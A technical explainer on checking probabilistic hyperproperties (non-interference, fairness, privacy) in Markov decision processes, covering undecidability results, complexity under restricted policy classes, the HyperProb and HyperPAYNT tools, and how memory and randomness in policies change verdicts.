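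A policy that satisfies the formula spells out an accepted word, and every accepted word gives such a policy. So an algorithm for checking PHL would also solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable. The policy's memory encodes the position in the word, because after n letters the policy must produce letter n + 1 whatever state the automaton is in. The device would therefore have to count rounds without limit, which no finite memory can do.

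Blindness is a form of non-interference in which the random outcomes are the secret and the policy's choices are the visible output. Blindness alone does not make formulas of this shape undecidable. Dimitrova and colleagues point out that the corresponding problem without probabilities is decidable, so their proof depends on the probability condition.

### A gap in the HyperPCTL proof

Ábrahám and colleagues use nearly the same MDP for HyperPCTL. Their formula starts two copies under one policy and requires the letters to match at every step with probability 1. HyperPCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P, so they express "infinitely often with positive probability" by nesting:

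P(◇(P(□(P(◇f(s)) = 1)) = 1)) > 0

In words, the run has a positive probability of reaching a state from which, with probability 1, a further visit to f is always certain. In a finite Markov chain, this is equivalent to visiting f infinitely often with positive probability. But a policy with unbounded memory can induce an infinite chain, where the two conditions can differ.

The device is a counterexample. Under the schedule of two, three, four and more charges, it survives forever with probability 0.58, but at every point it could still break later, so no state meets the nested condition, which requires certainty. Every other schedule fails too, because each round carries some risk and a schedule that stops using the device stops returning to "empty". The formula is therefore false even though the automaton accepts a word. The same step appears in the longer proof that Dobe and colleagues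 published in 2022.

The theorem still holds, because a simpler reduction avoids "infinitely often". Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, start from automata that read finite words. It is also undecidable whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above a given threshold λ. For HyperPCTL, we can add to the MDP a letter "stop" that leads from accepting states to a permanent state "accepted" and from all others to a permanent state "rejected". We then replace the nested condition with P(◇accepted(s)) > λ, so the formula is true exactly when a blind policy can spell out a word that the automaton accepts with probability above λ.

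Pontiggia and colleagues developed their version of the proof for a planning logic that has no nested probabilities. One policy controls the automaton, a second controls a copy of the alphabet with no randomness, and the two must choose the same letters. The second policy has no random outcomes to react to, so it fixes a word that the first must follow. The proof needs only one probability condition. It also shows that no algorithm can solve every planning problem for teams whose members each see their own state fully but cannot see their teammates' states.

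### Non-interference formulas are affected too

The PHL formula above may look too artificial to matter in practice. But Dimitrova and colleagues also prove undecidability for formulas of this form:

∀σ₁ … ∀σₙ. ((∀π₁:σ₁ … ∀πₙ:σₙ. ψ) → P ⋈ c)

Here ψ is a condition on the runs, P is a weighted sum of probabilities, ⋈ is an inequality sign and c is a number. The formula that compares policies with equal public inputs and different secret inputs has this form once we split its equality into two inequalities. The requirement that one warehouse robot's chance of success hardly depend on the other's plan also has this form.

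The proof again uses two policies, one that spells out a word and one that runs the automaton on it. A counterexample to a suitable "all policies" formula is then a pair of policies that spells out an accepted word. Undecidability means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every MDP and every formula of this form, though a particular warehouse may still be easy to analyse.

Some checks are still decidable over all general policies. According to Ábrahám and colleagues, these include HyperPCTL formulas with one universal policy quantifier and one bound on one probability, such as the requirement that every lending policy refuse applicant A with probability at most 0.4. The relational properties studied by Gerlach and colleagues are broader and cover many fairness comparisons. The other common way to regain decidability is to consider only memoryless deterministic policies.

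### Proving a formula with one combined policy

Dimitrova and colleagues offer two partial methods that keep history-dependent policies. The first can prove formulas of the form above, provided that any violation of ψ shows up after finitely many steps. It replaces the n separate policies with one combined policy that sees all n copies of the model:

1. Build an automaton that tracks whether the runs have satisfied ψ so far.
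2. Combine it with n copies of the MDP, and remove the choices that would violate ψ.
3. Rewrite the probability condition as an upper limit on a weighted sum with positive weights.
4. Use linear programming to compute the largest value of this sum that any combined policy can reach.

If this value is within the limit, the formula is true, because any set of separate policies is also a possible combined policy. If it exceeds the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the combined policy may have used information that the separate policies lack.

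For example, suppose one copy of a model tosses a fair coin and then names a side, the other copy only names a side, and the two must always name the same side. Separate policies can satisfy this only if both copies always name a side fixed in advance, so the first copy's guess matches the coin with probability 0.5. A combined policy can use the result of the toss to choose both guesses, so they match the coin with probability 1. The claim "the guess is right with probability at most 0.6" is therefore true for separate policies, but the method cannot prove it because the combined policy violates it.

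The method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formula. It applies to the robot example and to a differential privacy requirement on databases that change over time. Dimitrova and colleagues did not implement it, so its practical performance is unknown.

### Searching for a counterexample

The second method tries to refute a formula by searching for counterexamples among deterministic policies with a fixed amount of memory, of which there are finitely many. A synthesis tool proposes policies that satisfy ψ, and a model checker computes the probabilities they produce. If those probabilities violate the required inequality, the policies are a counterexample. Otherwise the method excludes those policies and tries again. If it runs out of candidates, the user can allow more memory, but the method can never find a counterexample that needs randomness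 or unlimited memory.

Running both methods side by side cannot settle every case. If at least one of them eventually succeeded on each case, running both would be an algorithm for deciding the problem, and no such algorithm exists.

Dimitrova and colleagues tested the second method on robots that start at different ends of a grid and try to reach the same cell. They required that the other robots' plans change a robot's chance of success by at most 0.25. The method found a counterexample in all six tests. With two robots, it took about 15 seconds on the smallest model, which had 16 states, and almost three minutes on the largest, which had 625.

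Adding a third robot on a four-by-four grid raised the total time to more than nine minutes, nearly all of it spent proposing policies. The ninth and last proposal took 460 seconds, while computing its probabilities took 0.6 seconds.

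## Does allowing only memoryless deterministic policies make checking decidable?

Yes, because a finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. An algorithm can list them and check the rest of the formula for each one. If the formula begins with ∃σ, the algorithm returns "yes" at the first policy that satisfies the rest, and "no" if none does. If the formula begins with ∀σ, it searches for a policy that fails. Ábrahám et al. and Dimitrova et al. both point out that their logics become decidable under this restriction.

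The result then applies only to the policies on the list, so it can differ from the result for general policies, as it does for the formula that excludes a probability of exactly one half.

The list of policies is also far too long to check one by one. Its length is the product of the number of actions in each state, so an MDP with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. If a formula compares two policies, there are 2²⁰⁰ pairs to check, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Practical tools therefore have to find an answer without checking every policy.

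### How hard the restricted problem is

Ábrahám and colleagues proved that, in the number of MDP states, the restricted problem is NP-complete for formulas with a single ∃σ and coNP-complete for those with a single ∀σ.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a policy. To show that a fair lending policy exists, someone can present one, and a checker only has to compute the applicants' chances under it. For a coNP problem, the "no" answers have such certificates. For example, one discriminatory policy is a certificate that not all policies are fair.

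"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Ábrahám and colleagues prove this by translating the satisfiability problem (SAT) into an MDP. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables x₁, x₂, … makes every clause in a list true. For example, the list might contain the clauses "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and "not x₁ or x₂ or x₃". The translation works as follows:

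1. One part of the MDP lets the policy choose a value for each variable in turn. The run shows + at step i if xᵢ is true and − if it is false.
2. Each clause has its own fixed run without choices. It shows + at step i if the clause contains xᵢ, − if it contains "not xᵢ", and neither sign if the variable is absent.
3. The formula requires a policy whose run shows the same sign as each clause's run at some step.

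In the example, making all three variables true produces the run + + +. The first clause's run is + + −, which matches this run at step 1, and the second clause's run is − + +, which matches it at step 2. The policy therefore satisfies the formula, and the assignment satisfies both clauses.

Every transition in this MDP has probability 1, so the problem is hard even without randomness. The formula is also the same for every SAT instance, and only the MDP grows. A polynomial-time algorithm for the restricted problem would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and modern solvers often solve large instances quickly.

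Dobe and colleagues note that HyperPCTL checking is also PSPACE-hard in the size of the formula, even for Markov chains, where there is no policy to choose. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and it contains both NP and coNP.

### Several policy quantifiers

For a fixed formula, adding quantifiers of the same type keeps the problem in the same complexity class. For example, if the formula begins with ∃σ₁∃σ₂, a pair of policies is still a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

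Formulas with alternating quantifiers are harder to check. For example, asking whether some fair lending policy approves at least as many applicants as every other fair policy gives a formula that begins with ∃σ∀σ′. A candidate σ is no longer enough to confirm the answer quickly, because the checker still has to rule out a better σ′. A nested search can do this by trying every σ′ for each σ. This takes exponential time, but the search only has to store one policy per quantifier at a time, so polynomial memory is enough if the number of starting states in the formula is fixed.

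*A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) proves matching results for a related logic, HyperSt². This logic describes games in which players take turns choosing actions and chance decides what follows. An MDP is such a game with one player. Because HyperSt² allows alternating quantifiers, it can state that a strategy is optimal or that a game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains if only that player changes strategy.

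For memoryless deterministic strategies, checking HyperSt² is PSPACE-complete if the number of state quantifiers is fixed. If the number is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential time, and Gerlach and colleagues leave its exact complexity open. These results do not transfer automatically to HyperPCTL, because HyperSt² fixes the starting states before the strategies. Gerlach and colleagues conjecture that neither logic can express everything the other can.

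### Turning the search into equations

Ábrahám and colleagues avoid listing policies by using a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions. Their algorithm translates the MDP and the formula into conditions that have a solution exactly when a suitable policy exists.

The secrecy example shows how the translation works. Let s₀ be the starting state with h > 0 and s₁ the one with h ≤ 0. In state s₂ the public number l is 1, in s₃ it is 2, and a run that reaches either state stays there. The question is whether some policy gives both starting states the same probability of reaching l = 1. The translation introduces these unknowns:

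- Each state has one action variable. Here a₀ and a₁ can each be α or β, and the other two states have only one action.
- Each part of the formula that is true or false has a truth variable for every tuple of states. With two copies of four states, there are 16 pairs.
- Each probability in the formula has a numerical variable between 0 and 1 for every tuple.

Conditions then connect the unknowns. For instance, the truth variable for "A and B" must be true exactly when the variables for A and B are both true. A universal quantifier over states becomes an "and" over all states, and an existential one becomes an "or".

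The main conditions concern the "until" operator, of which "eventually" is a special case. The probability of "φ until ψ" is 1 in a state where ψ holds, and 0 in a state where neither φ nor ψ holds. In any other state it is the average of the values in the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities under the chosen action. If xᵢ is the probability of eventually reaching l = 1 from state sᵢ, the conditions are:

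- x₂ = 1
- if a₀ = α, then x₀ = ¾x₂ + ¼x₃; if a₀ = β, then x₀ = ½x₂ + ½x₃
- if a₁ = α, then x₁ = ⅔x₂ + ⅓x₃; if a₁ = β, then x₁ = ½x₂ + ½x₃
- x₃ = x₃
- x₀ = x₁

The loop at s₃ gives the condition x₃ = x₃, which every number satisfies. A solver could therefore set x₃ to 1. Then "always α" would give x₀ = ¾ + ¼ = 1 and x₁ = ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, so a policy that leaks the secret would appear not to leak it.

To exclude such circular answers, Ábrahám and colleagues give each tuple of states a distance variable. If a non-target state has a positive probability of reaching the target, some possible next state must be a target or have a smaller distance. Distances that keep decreasing cannot form a cycle, so they guarantee a path to the target. The only state that can follow s₃ is s₃ itself, which does not have a smaller distance, so the solver has to set x₃ to 0. "Always α" then gives ¾ and ⅔, and the only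 solution is a₀ = a₁ = β.

The solution contains the policy, so a "yes" answer to an ∃σ formula comes with a witness. For a ∀σ formula, the algorithm encodes the negation and reverses the answer, so any solution gives a counterexample.

### Whether memory or randomness causes the trouble

Restricting policies to memoryless deterministic ones removes both memory and randomness, but decidability only requires removing memory. If a memoryless policy may randomise, its action variables in the equations become probabilities, one for each action in each state, and the probabilities for each state add up to 1. There are infinitely many such policies, but each one consists of finitely many numbers.

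In the lending example, these numbers are the probabilities p and q of approving A and B instead of reviewing them. A policy that stays within the tolerance and gives A a chance of at least 0.8 exists exactly when some p and q between 0 and 1 satisfy:

|0.3p − 0.3q| ≤ 0.05 and 0.6 + 0.3p ≥ 0.8

One solution is p = q = 0.7. In larger models, products of the unknowns also appear, because a run may pass through several randomised choices. The result is still a statement about finitely many real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and algorithms exist that decide every such statement.

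Allowing policies memory up to a fixed limit changes little. If a policy has at most k memory states, we can treat each combination of a model state and a memory state as a single state. The policy then needs one set of unknowns for each combination, and finitely many more to describe how its memory changes. For example, the coin-tossing policy that reaches the goal in the two-state MDP with probability 0.5 needs only two memory states.

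Gerlach and colleagues use this method to prove that HyperSt² is decidable for randomised strategies with at most k memory states, for any fixed k. The same reasoning applies to HyperPCTL, because each policy quantifier becomes a quantifier over finitely many real variables and each state quantifier becomes a finite "and" or "or".

Checking remains undecidable for deterministic policies with finite memory if the amount of memory has no fixed limit. The undecidability proof based on finite words allows only blind policies, and a policy that chose its letters at random would fail the test for blindness. The policies that matter are therefore deterministic. Each needs only enough memory to count through one finite word, but no limit on the length of that word is known in advance.

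| Policies allowed | Number of policies | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | finite | yes |
| At most k memory states, deterministic | finite | yes |
| Memoryless, randomised | infinite | yes |
| At most k memory states, randomised | infinite | yes |
| Finite memory without a fixed limit, deterministic | infinite | no |
| General | infinite | no |

Unbounded memory therefore causes the undecidability. A search that raises k one step at a time will eventually find a finite-memory witness if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and while it is running the user cannot tell which case applies.

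Randomised policies do require more computation. With deterministic policies, the transition probabilities are known once the solver has picked the actions, so the "until" equations are linear. Randomised policies make these equations nonlinear, and Gerlach and colleagues cite a running time for general real arithmetic that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Memory also adds variables. For two copies of a 100-state model, the number of state pairs rises from 10,000 to 40,000 if each policy has two memory states.

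### HyperProb

HyperProb is the tool that implements the SMT translation for memoryless deterministic policies. It is a Python program that reads the model through Stormpy, an interface to the model checker Storm, and passes the conditions to the SMT solver Z3. Ábrahám and colleagues tested an early version in 2020, and Dobe and colleagues published a faster one in 2022. They used four case studies:

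- *Timing attack.* HyperProb checks whether the attacker's final count depends on the key in the careless RSA implementation.
- *Password leakage.* A program compares a typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first difference. The time it takes reveals how many characters were right.
- *Thread scheduling.* HyperProb checks whether the secret number that one thread counts down affects the final public value.
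- *Die from a coin.* HyperProb looks for a way to simulate a fair six-sided die with tosses of a fair coin. Each policy is a different design, and all six outcomes must have probability exactly 1/6.

The first three are "all policies" questions about programs that leak, so the right answer is a counterexample. The fourth is a "some policy" question. The table gives total running times for one instance of each:

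| Case study | States | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attack, three key bits | 112 | 2,586 s | 185 s |
| Password leakage | 140 | 5,079 s | 372 s |
| Thread scheduling, secrets 0 and 15 | 35 | 1,667 s | 8 s |
| Die from a coin, choices in three states | 20 | 59,785 s | 20 s |

The models are small, yet the early version needed more than 16 hours for one with 20 states. Most of the improvement came from leaving out unnecessary variables. For example, the truth of "h > 0 in the first run" depends only on the first copy of the model, so the later version creates four variables for it in the secrecy example. The early version created one for each of the 16 pairs of states. For the timing attack with three key bits, this change reduced the number of variables from 175,728 to 51,184. The largest model in the 2022 tests, a password check with 234 states, still took 50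 minutes.

Dobe and colleagues also found a numerical error that may have made some of the 2020 results wrong. Stormpy stored transition probabilities as rounded decimals, so two probabilities that should have been equal could differ slightly, which matters a great deal when a formula requires exact equality. The 2022 version rebuilds each model with exact fractions.

In the die example, HyperProb confirmed the design with seven coin-tossing states that Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao published in 1976. It also found two other designs, one of which needs only six such states.

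### Judging a whole family of policies at once

*Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, now known as HyperPAYNT, that instead starts with the family of all permitted policies and tries to accept or reject the whole family in one step. It extends PAYNT, which searches for probabilistic programs with required properties.

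Suppose we want policies under which run 1 reaches its target with a probability no higher than run 2's. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the lowest and highest probability that any policy in the family can give run 1, and do the same for run 2. Ordinary model checking can do this quickly, because it treats each probability separately.
2. If run 1's highest value is no more than run 2's lowest, every policy in the family works, and the search is over.
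3. If run 1's lowest value is above run 2's highest, no policy in the family works. Discard the family.
4. Otherwise, take the policy that gives run 1 its lowest value and the policy that gives run 2 its highest. If the user's constraints allow this combination, it is a solution.
5. If they do not, find a state where the two choices conflict. Split the family according to the action taken there, and repeat the procedure for each part.

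In the lending model, suppose the lender must take the same action for A and B, and we want to know whether B can still have a strictly better chance than A. Over the whole family, each applicant's chance ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. B's advantage would be greatest if the lender reviewed A and approved B, but the constraint forbids this, so the search splits the family. In one part the lender approves both applicants, and each has a chance of 0.9. In the other it reviews both, and each has a chance of 0.6. The search discards both parts because neither can give B an advantage, so no such policy exists.

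Listing the policies would have been just as quick here. But if the model had 50 more states, each with two actions, that did not affect these chances, each of the two discards would remove 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵, at once. The search always ends because the family is finite, though in the worst case it splits the family down to single policies.

The input language supports constraints like the one in this example, which HyperProb does not. A user can require a policy to take the same action in several states, for instance because a robot's sensors cannot tell them apart, or require two policies to agree in a particular state, perhaps because an attacker can watch what happens there.

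HyperPAYNT covers less in other respects. It compares the probabilities of reaching targets, or expected rewards, in two separate runs, but not the runs step by step. It also does not handle alternating policy quantifiers. For an "all policies" question, it looks for a counterexample.

### How the two tools compared in 2023

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran both tools with a time limit of one hour. On the timing attack, password and thread-scheduling problems, HyperPAYNT found a counterexample in under a second, without splitting the family. HyperProb needed about nine minutes for the timing attack with 244 states. When the formula covered all observable results instead of only some, the number of variables rose to 1.2 million and HyperProb ran out of time, while HyperPAYNT still took less than a second.

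HyperProb did better on the die problem, solving a version with 20 states in about eight seconds. HyperPAYNT examined 452,000 families in an hour and covered only 8% of the roughly three billion policies. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing where to split. The six exact equalities probably contribute too, because a family whose bounds lie on both sides of 1/6 can be neither accepted nor discarded.

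The first set of bounds was enough for the three easy wins, so we learn little from them about the search itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore added seven harder problems in which a robot in a maze sometimes moves in the wrong direction. Each problem is to determine whether one starting position is better than another under every policy. HyperPAYNT solved all seven, while HyperProb solved only the two smallest.

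The number of states was a poor predictor of difficulty. HyperPAYNT took 29 minutes on one maze with 25 states but seven seconds on another with 48. The slower maze had about 2 × 10¹¹ policies, and the search settled it by computing bounds for about a million families of policies. Each computation replaced about 200,000 separate checks on average.

In another maze with 25 states, HyperPAYNT found a first solution in three minutes but took 80 minutes to search the whole family and establish that there were exactly four.

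The last experiments combined non-interference with limited memory. A robot earned rewards for moving back and forth between checkpoints, and could see only which directions were open. Two policies, one for each secret starting position, had to earn almost the same reward, so that an observer could not infer where the robot had started. They also had to choose the same actions in certain sensitive states. In mazes with 434 and 1,260 states, no pair of memoryless policies could meet both requirements and earn any reward.

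Andriushchenko and colleagues then gave each policy one bit of memory by doubling the model's states. Some pairs now met the privacy requirement and earned a reward, but the number of candidates in the larger maze rose from about three million to 10²⁵. When they set the required reward close to the maximum, HyperPAYNT took eight minutes to prove that no pair in the larger maze could meet it, and 26 minutes to prove the same for the smaller maze. With two bits of memory, HyperPAYNT could not finish within the hour.

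## When does the restriction give the wrong answer?

Memoryless deterministic policies are a subset of all policies, so a check limited to them can miss a policy, but any policy it finds does exist.

If a tool finds a memoryless deterministic lender that discriminates, the claim "every policy is fair" is false for general policies too. If it finds none, a lender with memory or randomness may still discriminate. For the claim "some policy is fair", finding one fair policy proves the claim. If the tool finds none, a fair policy with memory or randomness may still exist.

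| Claim | "True" for memoryless deterministic policies | "False" for memoryless deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy satisfies the requirement | may be false for general policies | also false for general policies |
| Some policy satisfies the requirement | also true for general policies | may be true for general policies |
| Mixed quantifiers | may be false for general policies | may be true for general policies |

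When a claim has mixed quantifiers, allowing a larger class of policies can make a true claim false or a false claim true. Suppose the lender's two actions give A a chance of 0.9 or 0.6, as before, but give B a chance of 0.95 or 0.5. Among deterministic policies, some policy for A gives a chance that no policy for B can match, because 0.9 is neither 0.95 nor 0.5. This claim is false for general policies, because a policy that approves B with probability 8/9 gives B exactly 0.9, and other mixtures match every other chance that A could have. Its negation, "for every policy for A, some policy for B gives the same chance", changes from false to true.

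Gerlach and colleagues show that a claim like this negation is true for general policies exactly when A's range of possible chances, here 0.6 to 0.9, lies inside B's, here 0.5 to 0.95. They leave open whether similar shortcuts exist for longer alternations of quantifiers.

### Seven mazes, four different verdicts

The robot mazes that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to test HyperPAYNT show how often the verdicts can differ. The requirement is that, under every policy, a robot that starts at s₁ reaches the target with at least as high a probability as one that starts at s₂:

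∀σ. P(◇target(s₁)) ≥ P(◇target(s₂))

Gerlach and colleagues checked the same seven mazes for general policies and compared the results:

| Maze | States | Memoryless deterministic policies | General policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 10 | true | false |
| splash-1 | 16 | false | false |
| splash-2 | 25 | true | false |
| larger-1 | 25 | false | false |
| larger-2 | 25 | true | false |
| larger-3 | 25 | false | false |
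| train | 48 | true | false |

All four "true" verdicts change, while the three "false" verdicts have to stay the same.

Gerlach and colleagues explain the cause with a smaller MDP. Runs can start at s₁ or s₂, and those from s₂ pass through s₁. At s₁ the policy chooses between actions α and β, and α gives the better chance of reaching the target. A memoryless deterministic policy makes the same choice at s₁ wherever the run began, so both starting states have equal chances. A policy with memory can choose α if the run began at s₁ and β if it began at s₂, which gives runs from s₁ the better chance. The requirement that both starts have equal chances under every policy is therefore true if only memoryless deterministic policies are considered, but false in general.

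In the mazes, a policy with memory can head for the target from s₂ and avoid it from s₁. For general policies, the requirement is therefore true only if the worst possible behaviour from s₁ does at least as well as the best possible behaviour from s₂. This is a much stronger condition than the one HyperPAYNT checked. For the four mazes, "true" is the useful answer if the robot cannot remember where it started, but it is wrong if the robot can.

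Randomness alone would not have changed these four verdicts. Suppose a memoryless policy randomises in some state t. The chance of reaching the target from a given start is A + B × v, where A is the probability of reaching the target without passing through t, B is the probability of reaching t first, and v is the chance of reaching the target from t. Only v depends on how the policy randomises in t. The difference between the two starts is

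(A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂) × v,

so it either rises steadily with v, falls steadily, or stays the same. Since v always lies between the lowest and highest values that single actions in t would give, one of those actions makes the difference at least as bad as the mixture does. Repeating this for each state turns any memoryless randomised violation into a deterministic one. A violation in the four mazes therefore requires memory.

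### When the two classes agree

Gerlach and colleagues also prove that the two classes give the same verdict for some relational properties. Their result covers the question of whether some policy can make a weighted sum of probabilities exceed a bound, or differ from a given number by more than a tolerance. By negation, it also covers "every policy keeps the two chances within 0.05 of each other". It does not cover "some policy keeps them within 0.05". Any one of the following conditions is enough:

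- *Each probability has its own policy quantifier.* The checker can then optimise each probability separately, and a memoryless deterministic policy is always among the best for a single probability. The requirement that a robot's success hardly depend on the janitor meets this condition because it compares two janitor policies.
- *Probabilities under the same policy share a starting state, and runs stay in a target once they reach it.* The policy then has nothing useful to remember.
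- *Probabilities under the same policy share a target, and their weights have the same sign.* One memoryless deterministic policy can then maximise all of them at once. An example is the requirement that the average of A's and B's chances never exceed 0.8.

A coin-tossing problem illustrates the condition about a shared starting state. John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased source is to draw two bits, return the first if they differ, and otherwise start again. Gerlach and colleagues let an adversary vary the bias, so that each bit is 0 with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61. A memoryless deterministic adversary can use 0.61 for the first bit of each pair and 0.59 for the second. The method then returns 0 with probability 0.521 and 1 with probability 0.479, a gap of about 0.042. Because the condition applies, no adversary with memory or randomness can make the gap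 larger. This agrees with the tool's verdicts of "false" for exact equality and "true" for a tolerance of 0.1.

The usual fairness formula for a single lender meets none of the three conditions. It uses one policy for two starting files and subtracts one applicant's chance from the other's. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the two classes agree, although they do in the original lending example.

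Rewriting the formula can remove this problem. Gerlach and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy with memory can behave like two separate policies when the runs start in different states. For general policies, a modeller can therefore replace "for every policy σ" with "for every pair of policies σ₁ and σ₂", one for each file, without changing whether the formula holds. Each probability then has its own quantifier, so a tool that checks only memoryless deterministic policies gives the right answer for general ones. HyperPAYNT accepts formulas with two policies, while HyperProb accepts only one.

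### Fair policies that need a coin or a memory

The restriction can also exclude fair policies. Suppose the lender in the original example has enough money to grant three loans for every four applications, and A and B apply equally often. Approving both applicants gives each a 0.9 chance of a loan, which is too expensive, and reviewing both gives each a 0.6 chance, which leaves money unused. Approving one and reviewing the other uses the full budget on average but discriminates. To give both a 0.75 chance, the lender has to choose between approval and review with equal probability for each applicant. A tool that considers only deterministic policies would report that no fair policy uses the full budget.

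A fair policy may need memory instead. The following story has the same structure as one of the counterexamples by Gerlach and colleagues. A mobile clinic leaves a depot for one of two villages. After visiting village 1 it returns to the depot, but once it reaches village 2 it stays there. The two villages should be equally likely to be visited at least once.

A memoryless policy chooses village 1 with the same probability p each time the clinic is at the depot. If p is less than 1, village 1's chance of a visit is p, while village 2 is certain to get one eventually. If p equals 1, village 1 is certain to get a visit and village 2 never gets one. The chances are therefore unequal for every p. A policy with one bit of memory can send the clinic to village 1 first and village 2 next, so both are certain to get a visit.

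If fairness means that the villages are equally likely to be visited infinitely often, the clinic needs both memory and randomness. It can toss a coin at the start and then either keep returning to village 1 or move to village 2 for good. Each village then has a chance of one half.

Memory can also improve privacy. In their non-interference experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for two policies that earn nearly the same reward from the same start but differ in as many choices as possible, so that an observer who sees only the reward learns little about the robot's behaviour. In the maze with 434 states, the best memoryless pair differed in 6 of 13 choices. With one bit of memory, the best pair differed in all 32, even though the required reward was higher. In the maze with 1,260 states, the improvement was smaller, from 8 of 15 choices to 22 of 38.

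### Fairness over time

In the examples so far, fairness compares people's chances across different runs. Fairness can also concern how an agent divides something among several people within one run. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of fairness depends on history.

They give the example of a programme that ships 20,000 vaccine doses a month for four months. Under one plan, country A receives all the doses for the first two months and country B receives them all for the last two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first plan leaves B without vaccine for two months. Whether a shipment to A in the third month would be fair depends on earlier shipments, which the current state may not record.

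Alamdari and colleagues score each person's position after a given history, for example by counting the doughnuts each child received, and combine the scores into one measure of fairness. They apply this measure only at the end for "long-term fairness", at regular intervals for "periodic fairness", and after every step for "anytime fairness". The two vaccine plans are equally fair by the long-term standard but not by the monthly one.

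A modeller can make a memoryless policy sufficient by adding the relevant history to the state, but this isn't always practical. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory can keep track of everyone's scores exactly when the scores have finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can tell which histories lead to each value. A tally that can grow without limit fails the first condition. Even a finite tally can make the model much larger. If three children share a box of 24 doughnuts, the tally can take 2,925 values, and recording it could multiply the number of states in the model by that factor.

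*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older decisions less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the agent runs. For example, if each doughnut counts for 10% less with every step, and the shop hands out one per step, no child's total can exceed 10. However, the agent gradually forgets old injustices.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) also uses history, defining every fairness measure as a function of past interactions. In its hiring example, one measure is the difference between the agent's hiring rates for men and women over a chosen period.

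A policy that randomises without memory can treat people equally on average and still produce lopsided results. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a website that shows advertisements from two companies that have paid the same amount. If the state records only that a visitor has arrived, a memoryless deterministic policy shows the same company's advertisement every time. Choosing each advertisement by a fair coin flip gives the companies equal chances, but in 34% of cases one of them gets at least seven of the first ten places.

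Strict alternation solves this problem with one bit of memory and no randomness, but it overrides all the website's own choices. Cano and colleagues instead propose a "shield", a small program that monitors the decisions and sometimes reverses one. The further the running average has drifted from the target, the more likely the shield is to reverse a decision that would push it further away. The shield uses memory and randomness to limit short-term imbalance and steer the long-run average towards the target while interfering as little as possible. The combined system therefore uses memory and randomness even if the original decision-maker is memoryless and deterministic.

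### Does the class include the trained agent?

A network that always outputs the same action for a given state is a memoryless deterministic policy. But many training methods, including the widely used policy-gradient methods, produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities.

Developers can make such an agent deterministic by always taking its most probable action, but this may change whether it is fair. Suppose a trained lender approves A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, and otherwise reviews them. Their chances of a loan are 0.753 and 0.747, so the gap is 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.05. If the lender always takes the most probable action, it approves A and reviews B, and the gap grows to 0.3.

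Some "true" verdicts for the restricted class also apply to an agent that samples its actions but has no memory. By the argument about the mazes, these include any verdict that every policy keeps the difference between two applicants' chances of reaching the same outcome within a tolerance. The argument does not cover requirements that compare two runs step by step.

Agents with memory have no such protection. A recurrent neural network passes a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next, so its action can depend on events that the current state does not record. Alamdari and colleagues trained one in a simulated bank that had to divide loans evenly between two groups over 40 steps while making a profit of at least 10%. The network learned to keep an approximate record of past loans. It scored better on fairness than some agents with explicit counters, but worse than the researchers'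 own method.

A modeller could in principle add a recurrent network's memory to the MDP's state, as with the doughnut tally, but a network that carries forward just 64 numbers of 32 bits each can have up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states, far too many to list.

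## Can checking all policies be cheaper than checking only the simple ones?

Checking all policies can be easier than checking only the memoryless deterministic ones if the property is relational, meaning that it compares only weighted sums of probabilities. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues published an algorithm that can often check such a property over general policies in polynomial time. They also proved that one of the problems it solves, deciding whether some policy makes two probabilities equal, is strongly NP-complete when only memoryless deterministic policies are allowed.

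The lending model shows why. General policies can give applicant A any chance of a loan from 0.6 to 0.9, so a checker needs only the two ends of that range to decide whether some general policy gives A exactly 0.75. Deterministic policies give A either 0.6 or 0.9. In a larger model, deterministic policies may produce billions of values between the ends, and a checker cannot tell from the ends alone whether 0.75 is one of them.

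### The general form

Gerlach and colleagues bring every property of this kind into one form:

∃σ₁ … ∃σₙ. q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₘPₘ ⋈ q

Each P is the probability of reaching a set of target states from a starting state under one of the policies. The coefficients q₁ to qₘ and the bound q are fixed numbers, which may be negative. The sign ⋈ can mean "greater than", "at least", "within ε of" or "more than ε away from". To check a claim about all policies, the checker tests its negation.

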